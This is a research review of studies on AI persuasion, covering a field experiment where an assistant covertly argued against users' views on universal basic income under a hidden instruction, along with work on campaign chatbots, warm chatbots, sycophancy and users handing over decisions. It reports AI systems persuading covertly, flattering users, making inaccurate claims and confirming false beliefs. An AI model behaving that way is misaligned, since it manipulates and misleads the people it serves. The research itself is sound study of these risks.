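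An AI also wouldn't need a sudden improvement to overtake experts, because only 5 points separated survey workers from coached champions in the contest. Steady improvement from 4 points to 10 would take an AI past all the human groups and change the headlines from "worse than the average person" to "better than the world's best".

To tell whether persuasiveness rises smoothly with capability or changes abruptly at some point, researchers would have to test old and new models on the same topics and in the same month, using the instruction that works best for each model. Even a smooth rise wouldn't show that old and new models persuade in the same way, since two different processes can produce the same average shift in opinion.

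### Is there a ceiling?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) put the ceiling at about 12 points in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, the first version of their single-message paper, but warned that it could be higher for models trained to persuade. Conversations have since exceeded that figure. In the British data, the researchers used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations with the most promising combinations of model, instruction and training. These moved people by 15.9 points on average, and moved those who were initially opposed by 26.5 points, but about 30% of the claims in them were inaccurate, compared with 16% overall.

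Later results have been similar. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) reports shifts of 12 to 16 points for advanced models in AISI's research. In the expert contest, the AI averaged 13.9 points, even with newer models, a well-tested instruction and topics chosen because they seemed easy to argue. This could be an early sign that influence is levelling off, but it is a weak one because the contest's average also includes the older GPT-4o and the experiments used different issues.

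Reading time is a better reason to expect a limit on what extra speed and volume can achieve. Reading everything the AI wrote in an average contest conversation would take more than nine minutes at 200 words a minute. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and people spent part of that time typing. Going from about 12 claims to 37 added about 4 points. If persuasion keeps rising with the logarithm of the number of claims, as the contest's results suggest, another 4 points would take more than 100 claims in total. At the same number of words per claim, those would take nearly half an hour to read. A faster model can't shorten that time, so further gains would have to come from choosing better claims or keeping people in the conversation for longer.

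People's existing opinions also limit how far they can be moved. Someone who already rates a policy at 90 out of 100 can move only 10 points further, so an average over everyone will understate how far a model moves its opponents. Among people who began the contest opposed to the AI's side, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* also points to theories of communication in which people can be persuaded only so far, but no experiment has located such a limit.

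### Memory, voice and the ability to act

If there is a limit to how much one typed conversation can influence someone, it may not apply to products that do other things. Memory probably adds little within a single conversation, since giving the models personal data hardly increased their influence in the British experiments. It could matter more if it let a chatbot return to Ruth's worry every week, but single-session trials can't test that.

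Voice could make chatbots more or less persuasive. People usually speak more slowly than others can read, so a talking chatbot would deliver fewer claims per minute, though it might seem warmer. Research on human persuaders gives little reason to expect a large change. Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text and attentive listening during video calls did not make people more persuasive.

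The ability to act is the least studied, and the most different from what a book or broadcast can do. Suppose Ruth's chatbot offers to submit her application for the exemption, and she agrees. Her opinion of the charge may stay at 50 out of 100, but she no longer has a reason to go to the council meeting and object. The chatbot has changed what she does by saving her the effort of applying, and a survey of her attitudes would show no effect. Changing what people do may be easier than changing their opinions, as with getting people to vote, but researchers would have to record actions to find out.

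## How much of this influence reaches people in ordinary use?

So far, fairly little of this influence reaches people in ordinary use. People rarely raise politics with a chatbot, and a passing remark about a policy changes their views far less than a conversation devoted to it. The best evidence is a field experiment in which a chatbot covertly argued a political case for eight weeks. It shifted its users' views about a tenth as much as one openly persuasive conversation did.

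### Eight weeks with a covert advocate

In the summer of 2026, Velez and colleagues emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, inviting them to use an AI assistant the researchers had built. It could search the web, read files and speak aloud, and it ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5. Users could import their instructions and preferences from the chatbot they already used. The 4,423 people who enrolled had four weeks to get used to the assistant, and the researchers paid them small amounts for tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

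The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups. In the first group, of 1,422 people, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against each person's existing view of a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone. The other two groups used the assistant without that instruction. At the end, the 632 people in one of those two groups also each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

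The hidden instruction let the assistant bring up UBI only if the conversation already touched on something like jobs, taxes or poverty, and then only once per conversation, in a sentence or two. Velez and colleagues chose UBI because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it fits naturally into talk about money. Participants received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

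The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the message, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and put suggested topics about money on the home page. By the end, 60% had seen the assistant mention UBI at least once, though it had come up in only about 3.4% of their conversations.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
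|---|---|---|
| Shift in views of UBI | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% interval | 0.00 to 0.07 SD | 0.31 to 0.41 SD |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no item | 1 pp | 21 pp |
| Typical length of the sentences naming UBI | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. On the yes-or-no item, the 1-point shift could easily be chance, since the interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no sign that the effect grew.

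### Why rarity is only part of the explanation

To estimate the effect on people who received the argument, Velez and colleagues divided the intent-to-treat effect by the share of people reached, as in the example of Ruth's city. They counted only people for whom the assistant had actually argued its assigned side, since some of its remarks about UBI were too hedged to qualify. Among those who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised that share by 51 percentage points:

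**0.034 SD ÷ 0.51 = about 0.07 SD**

This figure is about a fifth of the roughly 0.36 expected if the covert message had failed only because so few people received it, and even the top of its interval is 0.14. The roughly tenfold gap therefore combines a factor of two for people the message missed and a factor of five for its weaker effect on those it reached.

Receiving the message more often didn't seem to shift people's views further. The researchers replayed each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings they would give the assistant to persuade them. The third of users with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their views shifted no further. Both numbers are small, so this comparison doesn't show what 20 such conversations would do.

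Velez and colleagues suggest that a brief mention is much weaker than a sustained conversation full of information. The amount of text can't fully explain the difference, though. People who received the argument at least once received it about 2.7 times on average, or roughly 150 words naming UBI over eight weeks. That is about 70% as many words as in the overt conversation, but the effect was only a fifth as large. Users may not connect scattered remarks into an argument, or they may pay little attention to a remark about UBI when they have asked for help with a budget.

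Timing also favoured the overt conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while many of the covert remarks were days or weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had given the assistant an opening within the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. These people weren't a random group, so this is only weak evidence that the covert effect faded. The overt effect would probably have faded too. In the immigration experiment by Chen and colleagues, nearly two-fifths of a chatbot's effect remained after five weeks. At that rate, the overt effect of 0.36 SD would also fall to about 0.14 SD. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. The tenfold gap may therefore overstate how much the two effects would differ after a month.

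Secrecy probably did not make the message weak, because covert persuasion had a clear effect in an earlier test where users were already discussing the subject. In July, before the main experiment, the researchers tested another hidden instruction on the same platform and paid everyone to discuss social media with the assistant. For half the users, it argued that social media is good for mental health, and for the other half it gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved people by 0.17 SD more than the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 SD three weeks later, and after about nine weeks it was no longer distinguishable from zero.

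### What users noticed

Users didn't know the assistant's instructions, but on five-point scales, people in the covert group rated it 0.13 points higher than the control group did for trying to persuade them and 0.12 points higher for bias. They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend (by 0.13 points) and to keep using it (by 0.14 points). These differences are small, but each is more than twice as large as the shift in their views of UBI.

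They trusted the assistant as much as others did and sent about as many messages. But the message count is weak evidence that customers would stay, because the researchers were paying people to keep talking.

A more forceful instruction would probably have annoyed people more. Velez and colleagues took 437 opening messages that the assistant had answered with a covert mention of UBI, and generated new replies using the overt instruction. A model trained to predict which replies people like scored the covert version higher in 67% of the pairs. The researchers conclude that a company would struggle to make persuasion both effective and undetected by changing only a chatbot's instructions. The company could make the chatbot argue harder or raise politics more often, but users and outside observers would then be more likely to notice.

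### How often people talk about politics with a chatbot

Most conversations offer no opening for a political message. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in September. Its follow-up, *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), gives the shares for Election Day in November. Velez and colleagues also classified conversations on their own platform.

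| Where and when | Subject | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, August to September | Abortion | 0.04% |
| | Immigration | 0.3% |
| | The war in Iran | 0.7% |
| | The midterm elections | 0.7% |
| | Economic problems | 1.8% |
| | Everyday money and work | 4.5% |
| Anthropic, one week in September | Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
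| | Whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
| Anthropic, Election Day | Politics, broadly defined | About 10% |
| | Elections or voting | More than 5% |

A small share of conversations can still involve a large share of people. At September's rates, someone who talks with a chatbot ten times a week would have a conversation about elections roughly every 20 weeks and one that touches on politics roughly every two weeks. In the field experiment, people in the covert group had about 65 conversations each, so a message that appeared in 3.4% of conversations reached 60% of users. If the mentions had been spread evenly across conversations, they would have reached almost 90%. Some users evidently talked about money often and heard about UBI repeatedly, while others never did.

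People who bring up politics with a chatbot are also likely to be the most interested in it, and Velez and colleagues point out that such people are usually the hardest to persuade. Anthropic's second analysis suggests an exception. Most users asked for information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood, but in judicial races and on ballot measures they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide. A voter who has never heard of either judge has no opinion to defend and may not consult anything else. Any effect of chatbots on votes might therefore be largest in these contests, even though few people discuss them.

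Chatbots can also influence people through news. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, reports in *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) that the share of people who use a chatbot for news each week rose from 7% to 10% in a year. Only 1% call AI their main source of news. Use is highest among the young (17% in the youngest group, 5% in the oldest) and among people who are extremely interested in news (19%). Overall, 20% of people trust news from chatbots, compared with 44% of those who use them.

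These people are mostly looking for something in particular. The Reuters Institute contrasts this deliberate use with social media, where people often come across news by accident. Among those who get news from chatbots, the most common use is asking a follow-up question, reported by 42%. A third ask the chatbot whether a news source is reliable, which could extend its influence to other media. If Ruth asks whether to believe her local paper, the answer may affect how she reads its later articles about the road charge.

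### The price of a persuaded voter

A campaign that wants to use a persuasive chatbot must first find people willing to talk to it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried three ways to recruit them and compared the costs with those of an unskippable YouTube advertisement. They assumed that a conversation would raise support for a policy by 5 percentage points in the long run, as in their immigration experiment.

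| How the campaign reaches people | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| The same, with $1 for taking part | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Prolific, a website for paid surveys | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |

The last column is the cost of one contact divided by its effect, so for a chatbot $3.68 ÷ 0.05 gives about $74 per persuaded voter. This makes chatbots look cheaper than advertising, but the comparison depends heavily on the effect assumed for the advertisement, 0.05 percentage points. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in an experiment would survive in a real campaign. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, because real campaigns often have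 minimal effects. With the median answer, the advertisement would have an effect of 0.7 percentage points and cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than a chatbot.

The researchers applied no such discount to the chatbot, and they acknowledge that this may exaggerate its effect. People who came from the Meta advertisements seemed less willing to engage than the survey participants. The term "persuaded voter" also overstates the result, since the experiment measured support for a policy, not votes.

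The cost breakdown is more reliable than the comparison. Each conversation cost $3.68, of which only about 5 cents paid for running the AI and the rest paid for people's attention. Cheaper models would therefore hardly lower the total, but a model with twice the lasting effect would halve the cost per voter persuaded, provided that people still agreed to talk.

Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73, or fewer than one in 100, wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimate that if a campaign showed the advertisement to 130 million American adults and the rate held, it would get about 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 voters. They estimate that a month of YouTube advertisements could reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000. The two methods therefore persuade almost the same share of the people who see an advertisement, about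 0.04% for the chatbot and 0.05% for YouTube. The chatbot has a much larger effect on each participant, but this only makes up for losing 99% of the audience.

Unlike a campaign, a company with a popular chatbot already has people's attention. But its users have come to talk about something else, which is the same difficulty Velez and colleagues ran into.

### When the chatbot texts first

During the 2026 midterms, some American campaigns texted voters and let a chatbot handle the replies. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a person almost always writes the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter answers. One supplier, Convos, worked on 10 campaigns in 2025 and hoped for more than 100 in 2026, but had about half that number by July. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that Ace Parsi, a congressional candidate in West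 Virginia, used the technology although he described himself as "personally pretty against AI".

Most voters who received texts from political AI chatbots didn't reply. Before a state Supreme Court election in April, a group supporting the liberal candidate texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 replied, or about 1%, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Another supplier, Vector Political, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, also about 1%. Its partner Marty Santalucia gave a higher reply rate of 5% to 10%, but said that only 10% to 20% of those who replied exchanged ten or more texts. That means 0.5% to 2% of recipients had these longer exchanges, which is consistent with the company's 1% if it counted only longer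 exchanges as conversations.

These numbers come from campaigners and the companies that supply them, and they measure replies rather than changes of opinion. If all 10,000 people who replied in Wisconsin had held a proper conversation with the chatbot, the 5-point lasting effect that Chen and colleagues assume would mean it persuaded about 500 of them, or 0.05% of everyone who received a text. The liberal candidate won easily, so an effect of that size couldn't have decided the race, and it would have been too small to detect in the result.

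Besides trying to persuade voters, the chatbots record what each one cares about, and campaigns use this to shape later messages. A voter the chatbot failed to persuade may still influence what the candidate tells other voters.

### Is the threat overstated?

Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, thinks that being persuasive is easy, that getting someone's attention is difficult, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Simon expects such obstacles to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, whether people use it for good or ill.

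Tadepalli goes further and argues that there is no evidence of effective AI persuasion outside experiments, at least in elections and on social media. Participants in a study have already volunteered their attention, and they tend to treat the AI as a trustworthy source. Elsewhere a persuader faces people who are busy, suspicious or committed to the other side. Tadepalli offers several kinds of evidence:

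- Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that and lost badly.
- If AI messages had changed minds late in the race, Republicans should have done better than their polls. Instead the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.
- In one campaign that used AI texting, 1.7% of the targeted voters responded.
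- OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models covered five of them. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread.

This evidence is good for ruling out a very large effect but less useful for detecting a small or local one. An advertisement made with AI is a static message, so its failure doesn't show how conversations with AI affect people. The polls could have been wrong for many reasons, and a four-point error would hide an effect of a point or less. Researchers needed voting records from thousands of towns to detect even the effect of Fox News.

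Linch also gives more weight to the apparent scarcity of AI persuasion in the world than to the experiments. Linch estimates, with moderate uncertainty, that AI's overall persuasive ability is between that of a typical person and a typical professional. This estimate uses a broader definition of persuasion than most trials do, because it includes building relationships and capturing attention.

The field experiment is the sceptics' best evidence, though its limitations don't all bias the result in the same direction. Several features made persuasion easier than usual. UBI is an unfamiliar policy with supporters in both parties, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue. The payments and suggested topics also gave the assistant more opportunities to persuade.

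Other features of the study also limited the assistant's influence. It could make its case only in passing, and nobody had trained the underlying models to persuade, although such training made models more persuasive in the British experiments. The researchers also did not steer it towards biased sources. Participants had used it for only about four weeks beforehand, and they knew that the study might expose them to persuasive information. A company could also tilt a chatbot's answers on many subjects instead of one, which would create far more opportunities to influence users. Velez and colleagues reply that this would also give outside auditors more chances to detect the bias.

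The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the fear that a company could swing opinion on an issue by quietly adding a line to its chatbot's instructions. It is less informative about people who ask for advice. When Ruth asks a chatbot whether she should support the road charge, she has chosen the topic and is already attentive to it, so her conversation is much more like the overt one than the covert ones. Such requests are still rare, but the share of Claude conversations about elections rose about tenfold between late September and Election Day. Velez and colleagues expect the opportunities for persuasion to grow as people rely on chatbots for more of their daily lives.

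The estimated 1-point covert effect on the yes-or-no item is a little larger than Fox News's effect on a town's vote, which was probably enough to decide the 2000 election. The comparison overstates the chatbot's influence, because the 1 point could be chance and concerns an unfamiliar policy, while Fox changed votes for president. Still, Velez and colleagues accept that effects of this size could matter in a close election.

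### Reaching people who did not ask

Television viewers expect interruptions, so a political advertisement in the middle of a football match doesn't make them distrust the match.

A chatbot can also bring up a subject the user didn't ask about, but people notice. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects, including baseball and sinus treatments. Any user could see that the answer had nothing to do with the question, and the episode soon reached the opinion pages of the *New York Times*. Broadcasting can therefore expose almost everyone watching to a weakly persuasive message, while a chatbot's more persuasive messages mainly reach people who have raised the subject.

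That difference comes partly from how companies design chatbots, which they can change. In the field experiment, the news digest and the suggested topics helped raise the share of the covert group who had encountered UBI from a third to 60% in three weeks. The researchers estimate that reaching that share at the earlier pace would have taken 11 more weeks. These features let the platform choose subjects for its users, much as a news editor does, while the chatbot could still answer whatever they asked next. A company could add such features without making its model more capable.

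## What do weeks and months of use do?

In trials lasting several weeks, people became slightly more attached to a chatbot, and one that kept agreeing with them could leave them slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people. The trials found no lasting gain in well-being and little sign of a loss. None ran for more than four weeks, so there is no evidence on chatbots yet that is comparable to the evidence on years of watching Fox News or Globo.

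### Bonds with someone who cannot answer

In 1956, Donald Horton and Richard Wohl's *Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction* described how audiences grow close to radio and television performers. Hosts talked to the camera as if to a friend and left room for the viewer's imagined reply, and regular viewers came to feel that they knew the host. Horton and Wohl called this "intimacy at a distance". The host controlled the relationship and did not know the viewer, who could do nothing to develop it and could only switch off if dissatisfied.

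A chatbot removes some of these limits. Ruth can tell it about her father and get a reply about him, and if it stores earlier conversations, it can ask the following week how the hospital visit went. Unlike a television viewer who feels known by the host, a chatbot user who feels known is partly right, because the system may have a record of what they said, though having that record doesn't make it a friend.

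Researchers still use Horton and Wohl's word, "parasocial", for these bonds. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that parasocial bonds with AI are already common. They surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had turned to AI for company, conversation or comfort in the previous year, and 4% did so daily. Most used general-purpose products such as ChatGPT.

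### Wanting more while liking it less

The same 2,028 people then took part in a four-week trial, run with AISI. Kirk and colleagues made five versions of a Llama model, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. They set the warmth by strengthening or weakening a pattern in the model's internal activity, which was more precise than a written instruction and harder for users to override. Each participant talked with one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. The researchers also randomized whether people discussed emotional or political topics, and whether the model could see their earlier conversations.

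In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions about 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 0-to-100 scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the warm versions slightly less engaging and the cold ones more engaging than at first. They never found the warm versions more helpful than the cold ones.

Attachment grew over the same weeks. Every week participants rated how sad they felt when their conversations ended. These ratings averaged 6 points higher among users of the warm versions, and they rose in every group, fastest with the warm versions. Yet people felt less and less understood. At the end, users of the warm versions were 5.8 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues relate this to the distinction in addiction research between liking something and wanting it. Gausen, a member of the same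 team, says that people "sought more AI companionship even as they were enjoying it less", although the trial measured what people said they wanted, not what they later did.

The comparison with addiction needs care. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose access, and viewers also miss a television series when it ends. Given the option, 44% of participants spent extra time saying goodbye to the model, but users of the cold versions did so about as often as users of the warm ones. Judged by their individual trends, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Using a warm version instead of a cold one added about one more person in every 23 to that group, or one in every 11 if the conversations were also emotional.

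A moderately warm version produced the most attachment, more than the warmest one, perhaps because people find an AI that claims to live a human life off-putting. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that warmth rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was already fairly close to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment.

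After a month, people who used a warm version were also more inclined to think that AI is really conscious, by 4.9 points compared with users of the cold versions. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the same questions a month later. The difference was 0.9 points, which could be chance. Nobody had told the models to argue that AI is conscious, so this is influence without an attempt to persuade, and a trial of one conversation would have missed it. The larger effect may just reflect the amount of warmth, since twenty conversations contain far more of it than one. The effect of the single conversation also had a month to fade.

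### What memory adds

Within a single conversation, personal data makes a chatbot only slightly more persuasive. Memory might matter more over time if it lets a bond develop in a way that the broadcasts Horton and Wohl described could not. The first trials suggest memory's effects are modest.

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot remembered nothing from day to day, a second group's received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third group's received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the person's life and personality. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot each day, found it more competent and useful, and described their conversations as more intimate. Compared with no personalisation, neither kind made people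 feel closer to the chatbot or accept more impossible suggestions in a test where it proposed new uses for a household object.

People using the chatbot with memory revealed about 0.25 more personal details per conversation each day, compared with 0.16 for those using one without memory. They didn't notice this, since they rated their conversations as no more intimate than the others did. On the first day, both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice. The chatbot with memory had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to adapt to the user probably explain the reluctance better than memory does.

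The trial by Kirk and colleagues lasted longer and gave similar results. Participants noticed whether the model could see their earlier conversations, rating its memory at 84 out of 100 if it could and 33 if it couldn't. But memory made no difference to how engaging or likeable they found the model, and it moved their view of the model from tool towards friend by only 3 points, compared with 14 for warmth. Even among people whose model remembered nothing, those with a warm version felt it was more personalised to them. The television host also made viewers feel known without knowing anything about them.

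These results provide little evidence about a product that holds years of conversations, emails and appointments, because there isn't much to remember after five days, or even twenty short talks.

### Loneliness and heavy use

People who talk to a chatbot for longer each day tend to be lonelier, but it is hard to tell which causes which. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab, working with researchers from OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to typing, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

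Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages from 1 minute to almost 28. Those who used ChatGPT for longer were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. But participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose closest friend moved away in the second week might have become lonelier and therefore talked more with ChatGPT, and adjusting for loneliness at the start wouldn't account for that. To test the effect of heavy use, researchers would have to assign some people to half an hour a day and others to five minutes.

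Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did time spent with other people. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot.

The comparisons between the assigned groups look more reliable, but they are still weak evidence that speaking to a chatbot protects anyone from loneliness. The March 2025 version of the paper reports that people who spoke to the chatbot were less lonely than those who typed, and that people assigned personal topics were lonelier than those who chose their own. Both differences are very small. The researchers also adjusted them for time spent with the chatbot, which the assignment itself had changed. People with the expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, while those who typed spent 4.4. Adjusting for something the treatment affects can create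 a difference that isn't really there.

### Influence by agreement

A chatbot can also influence people by telling them they are right. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for an AI's tendency to agree with users or flatter them.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed what users had done, or planned to do, 49% more often. The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every one of these posts, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

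In the most realistic of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who talked with a sycophantic version rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those who talked with a non-sycophantic one. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or try to mend the relationship. The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel and read a single reply. In one of these, it made no difference whether people believed the reply came from an AI or a person.

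The replies in these experiments may have influenced users partly by leaving things out. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or their view of the quarrel. A user could come away with a more one-sided view without reading any false claims.

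Agreement may not explain the whole effect. In the imagined quarrels, the alternative reply took the forum's side and told people they were wrong, so the experiments partly measured the effect of criticism. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, instead compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that took neither side. In one test with 1,099 people, discussing a conflict once with the sycophantic chatbot didn't make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than discussing it with the neutral one did. Cheng and colleagues asked slightly different questions, but the result suggests that part of the gap they found came from the chatbot that disagreed.

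Ibrahim and colleagues then ran a three-week trial in which they randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal dilemmas, such as whether to end a friendship. The chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations.

At the end of the study, people with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one, rating their interactions with others at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 (a difference of 0.20 SD). They spent as much time with other people as before, and there was no clear change in how well they felt other people understood them. But while the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the AI by 0.56 points, the gap in the sycophantic group was only 0.13. The sycophantic group had also become nearly as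 inclined to ask the chatbot for advice as to ask friends and family.

The researchers chose dilemmas in which uncritical agreement could do harm, so agreement may matter less in everyday use. They also found no effect on intellectual humility or on how favourably people rated themselves compared with the average person.

Many people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. People in the three-week trial were also more willing to act on the sycophantic chatbot's advice than on the other two's, so an AI that disagrees may lose some influence even when its advice is better.

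Such preferences can shape a product without anyone planning it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the model had become too flattering. The company later said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal and had not tested specifically for sycophancy before release. The flattery was so obvious that users complained at once, but a milder increase might have gone unnoticed.

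### Handing over a judgement

Some users go further than seeking agreement and ask a chatbot to judge or decide for them. To find out how often this happens, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had Claude classify 1.5 million of its own conversations with consumers from one week in December 2025. They looked for three patterns:

- the AI confirms or creates a false belief, for example by agreeing that a user is the target of a plot
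- the user hands over a moral judgement, such as whether a partner is a bad person
- the user hands over a personal decision or action

Ruth would fit the last pattern if she asked the chatbot what to say to the council and sent its letter without considering whether it expressed her view. Sharma and colleagues describe these conversations as having the "potential" to disempower people, because a transcript rarely shows what someone did next.

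Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false belief, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two patterns each reached a severe level in 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 conversations. Anthropic's summary emphasises that the vast majority of conversations showed no meaningful potential for any of these patterns. But in a service with 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 severe cases daily.

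The risk also depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate level of one of the three patterns, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Software made up about 40% of all use, so a low overall rate can reflect how many people use Claude to write code.

When a conversation encouraged a false belief, the user had usually proposed the belief and asked for confirmation. The AI confirmed it, and the user built on the answer. In conversations about romance, some users asked for the exact wording of every message, sent it, and came back for the next one, sometimes for more than 100 exchanges. A few later regretted this, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of an action the user's own values wouldn't have supported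 in 0.018%. These figures are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot.

People gave a thumbs-up to conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment more often than to conversations in general. This was true even when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, though not when they had acted in a way they regretted. Training models on such ratings alone could therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this with one of Anthropic's preference models, which predict the replies people will favour and are used to train chatbots. Choosing replies by its scores did not make disempowering answers much more or less common.

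In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, all three patterns became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear. As models make fewer simple mistakes, people may send fewer complaints about code, so personal conversations would make up a larger share of the ratings. Users may also have become more willing to discuss private problems. The study looked at each conversation separately, so it can't show whether the same person handed over more decisions over those months.

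Handing over a task or decision does not always do harm. Patients rely on doctors, and Sharma and colleagues point out that a person who navigates by satellite has lost the skill of steering by the stars but still chooses where to go. Losing a skill matters more if people need it to see their situation clearly or to act on their own values. King Thamus made a similar complaint about writing, that it would weaken memory. None of these studies tested how well people judge without the chatbot after months of use.

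### Did anyone end up better or worse off?

Kirk and colleagues found that a conversation with a warm model improved people's mood by about 2.5 points more than one with a cold model, but this advantage shrank over the month. By the end, warmth had made no difference to emotional health (0.00 SD, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05). Its effects on loneliness and social connection were also indistinguishable from zero. These results are precise enough to make it unlikely that four weeks with a warm chatbot helps or harms the average person much.

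People who discussed emotional topics finished the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 SD. Kirk and colleagues suspect a missed opportunity more than direct harm, because the emotional group did no worse than people who had talked with the AI only once, while the political group did better. But the one-time users were in a separate trial, and the two samples may have differed, since discussing British policy with a chatbot seems unlikely to improve emotional health.

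Other studies have also found little change in well-being. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot affected well-being no differently from a neutral or challenging one. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Lennart Luettgau and others in which people followed a chatbot's advice about health, careers and relationships, but doing so did not make them happier. However, Fang and colleagues cite earlier research in which chatbots reduced loneliness, at least briefly. Even brief relief can be worth having, especially for someone with nobody else to talk to. Averages may also miss serious harm to a few vulnerable users, and trials of this size would rarely detect it.

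The trials tell us more about which kind of chatbot to use than about whether to use one.

| Trial | People and length | What the researchers randomised | People without regular AI conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 for four weeks | Warmth, topic and memory | A separate trial with one conversation |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 for four weeks | Typing or voice, and type of topic | None |
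| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 for three weeks | Agreement, neutrality, challenge or no AI | A randomly chosen group |
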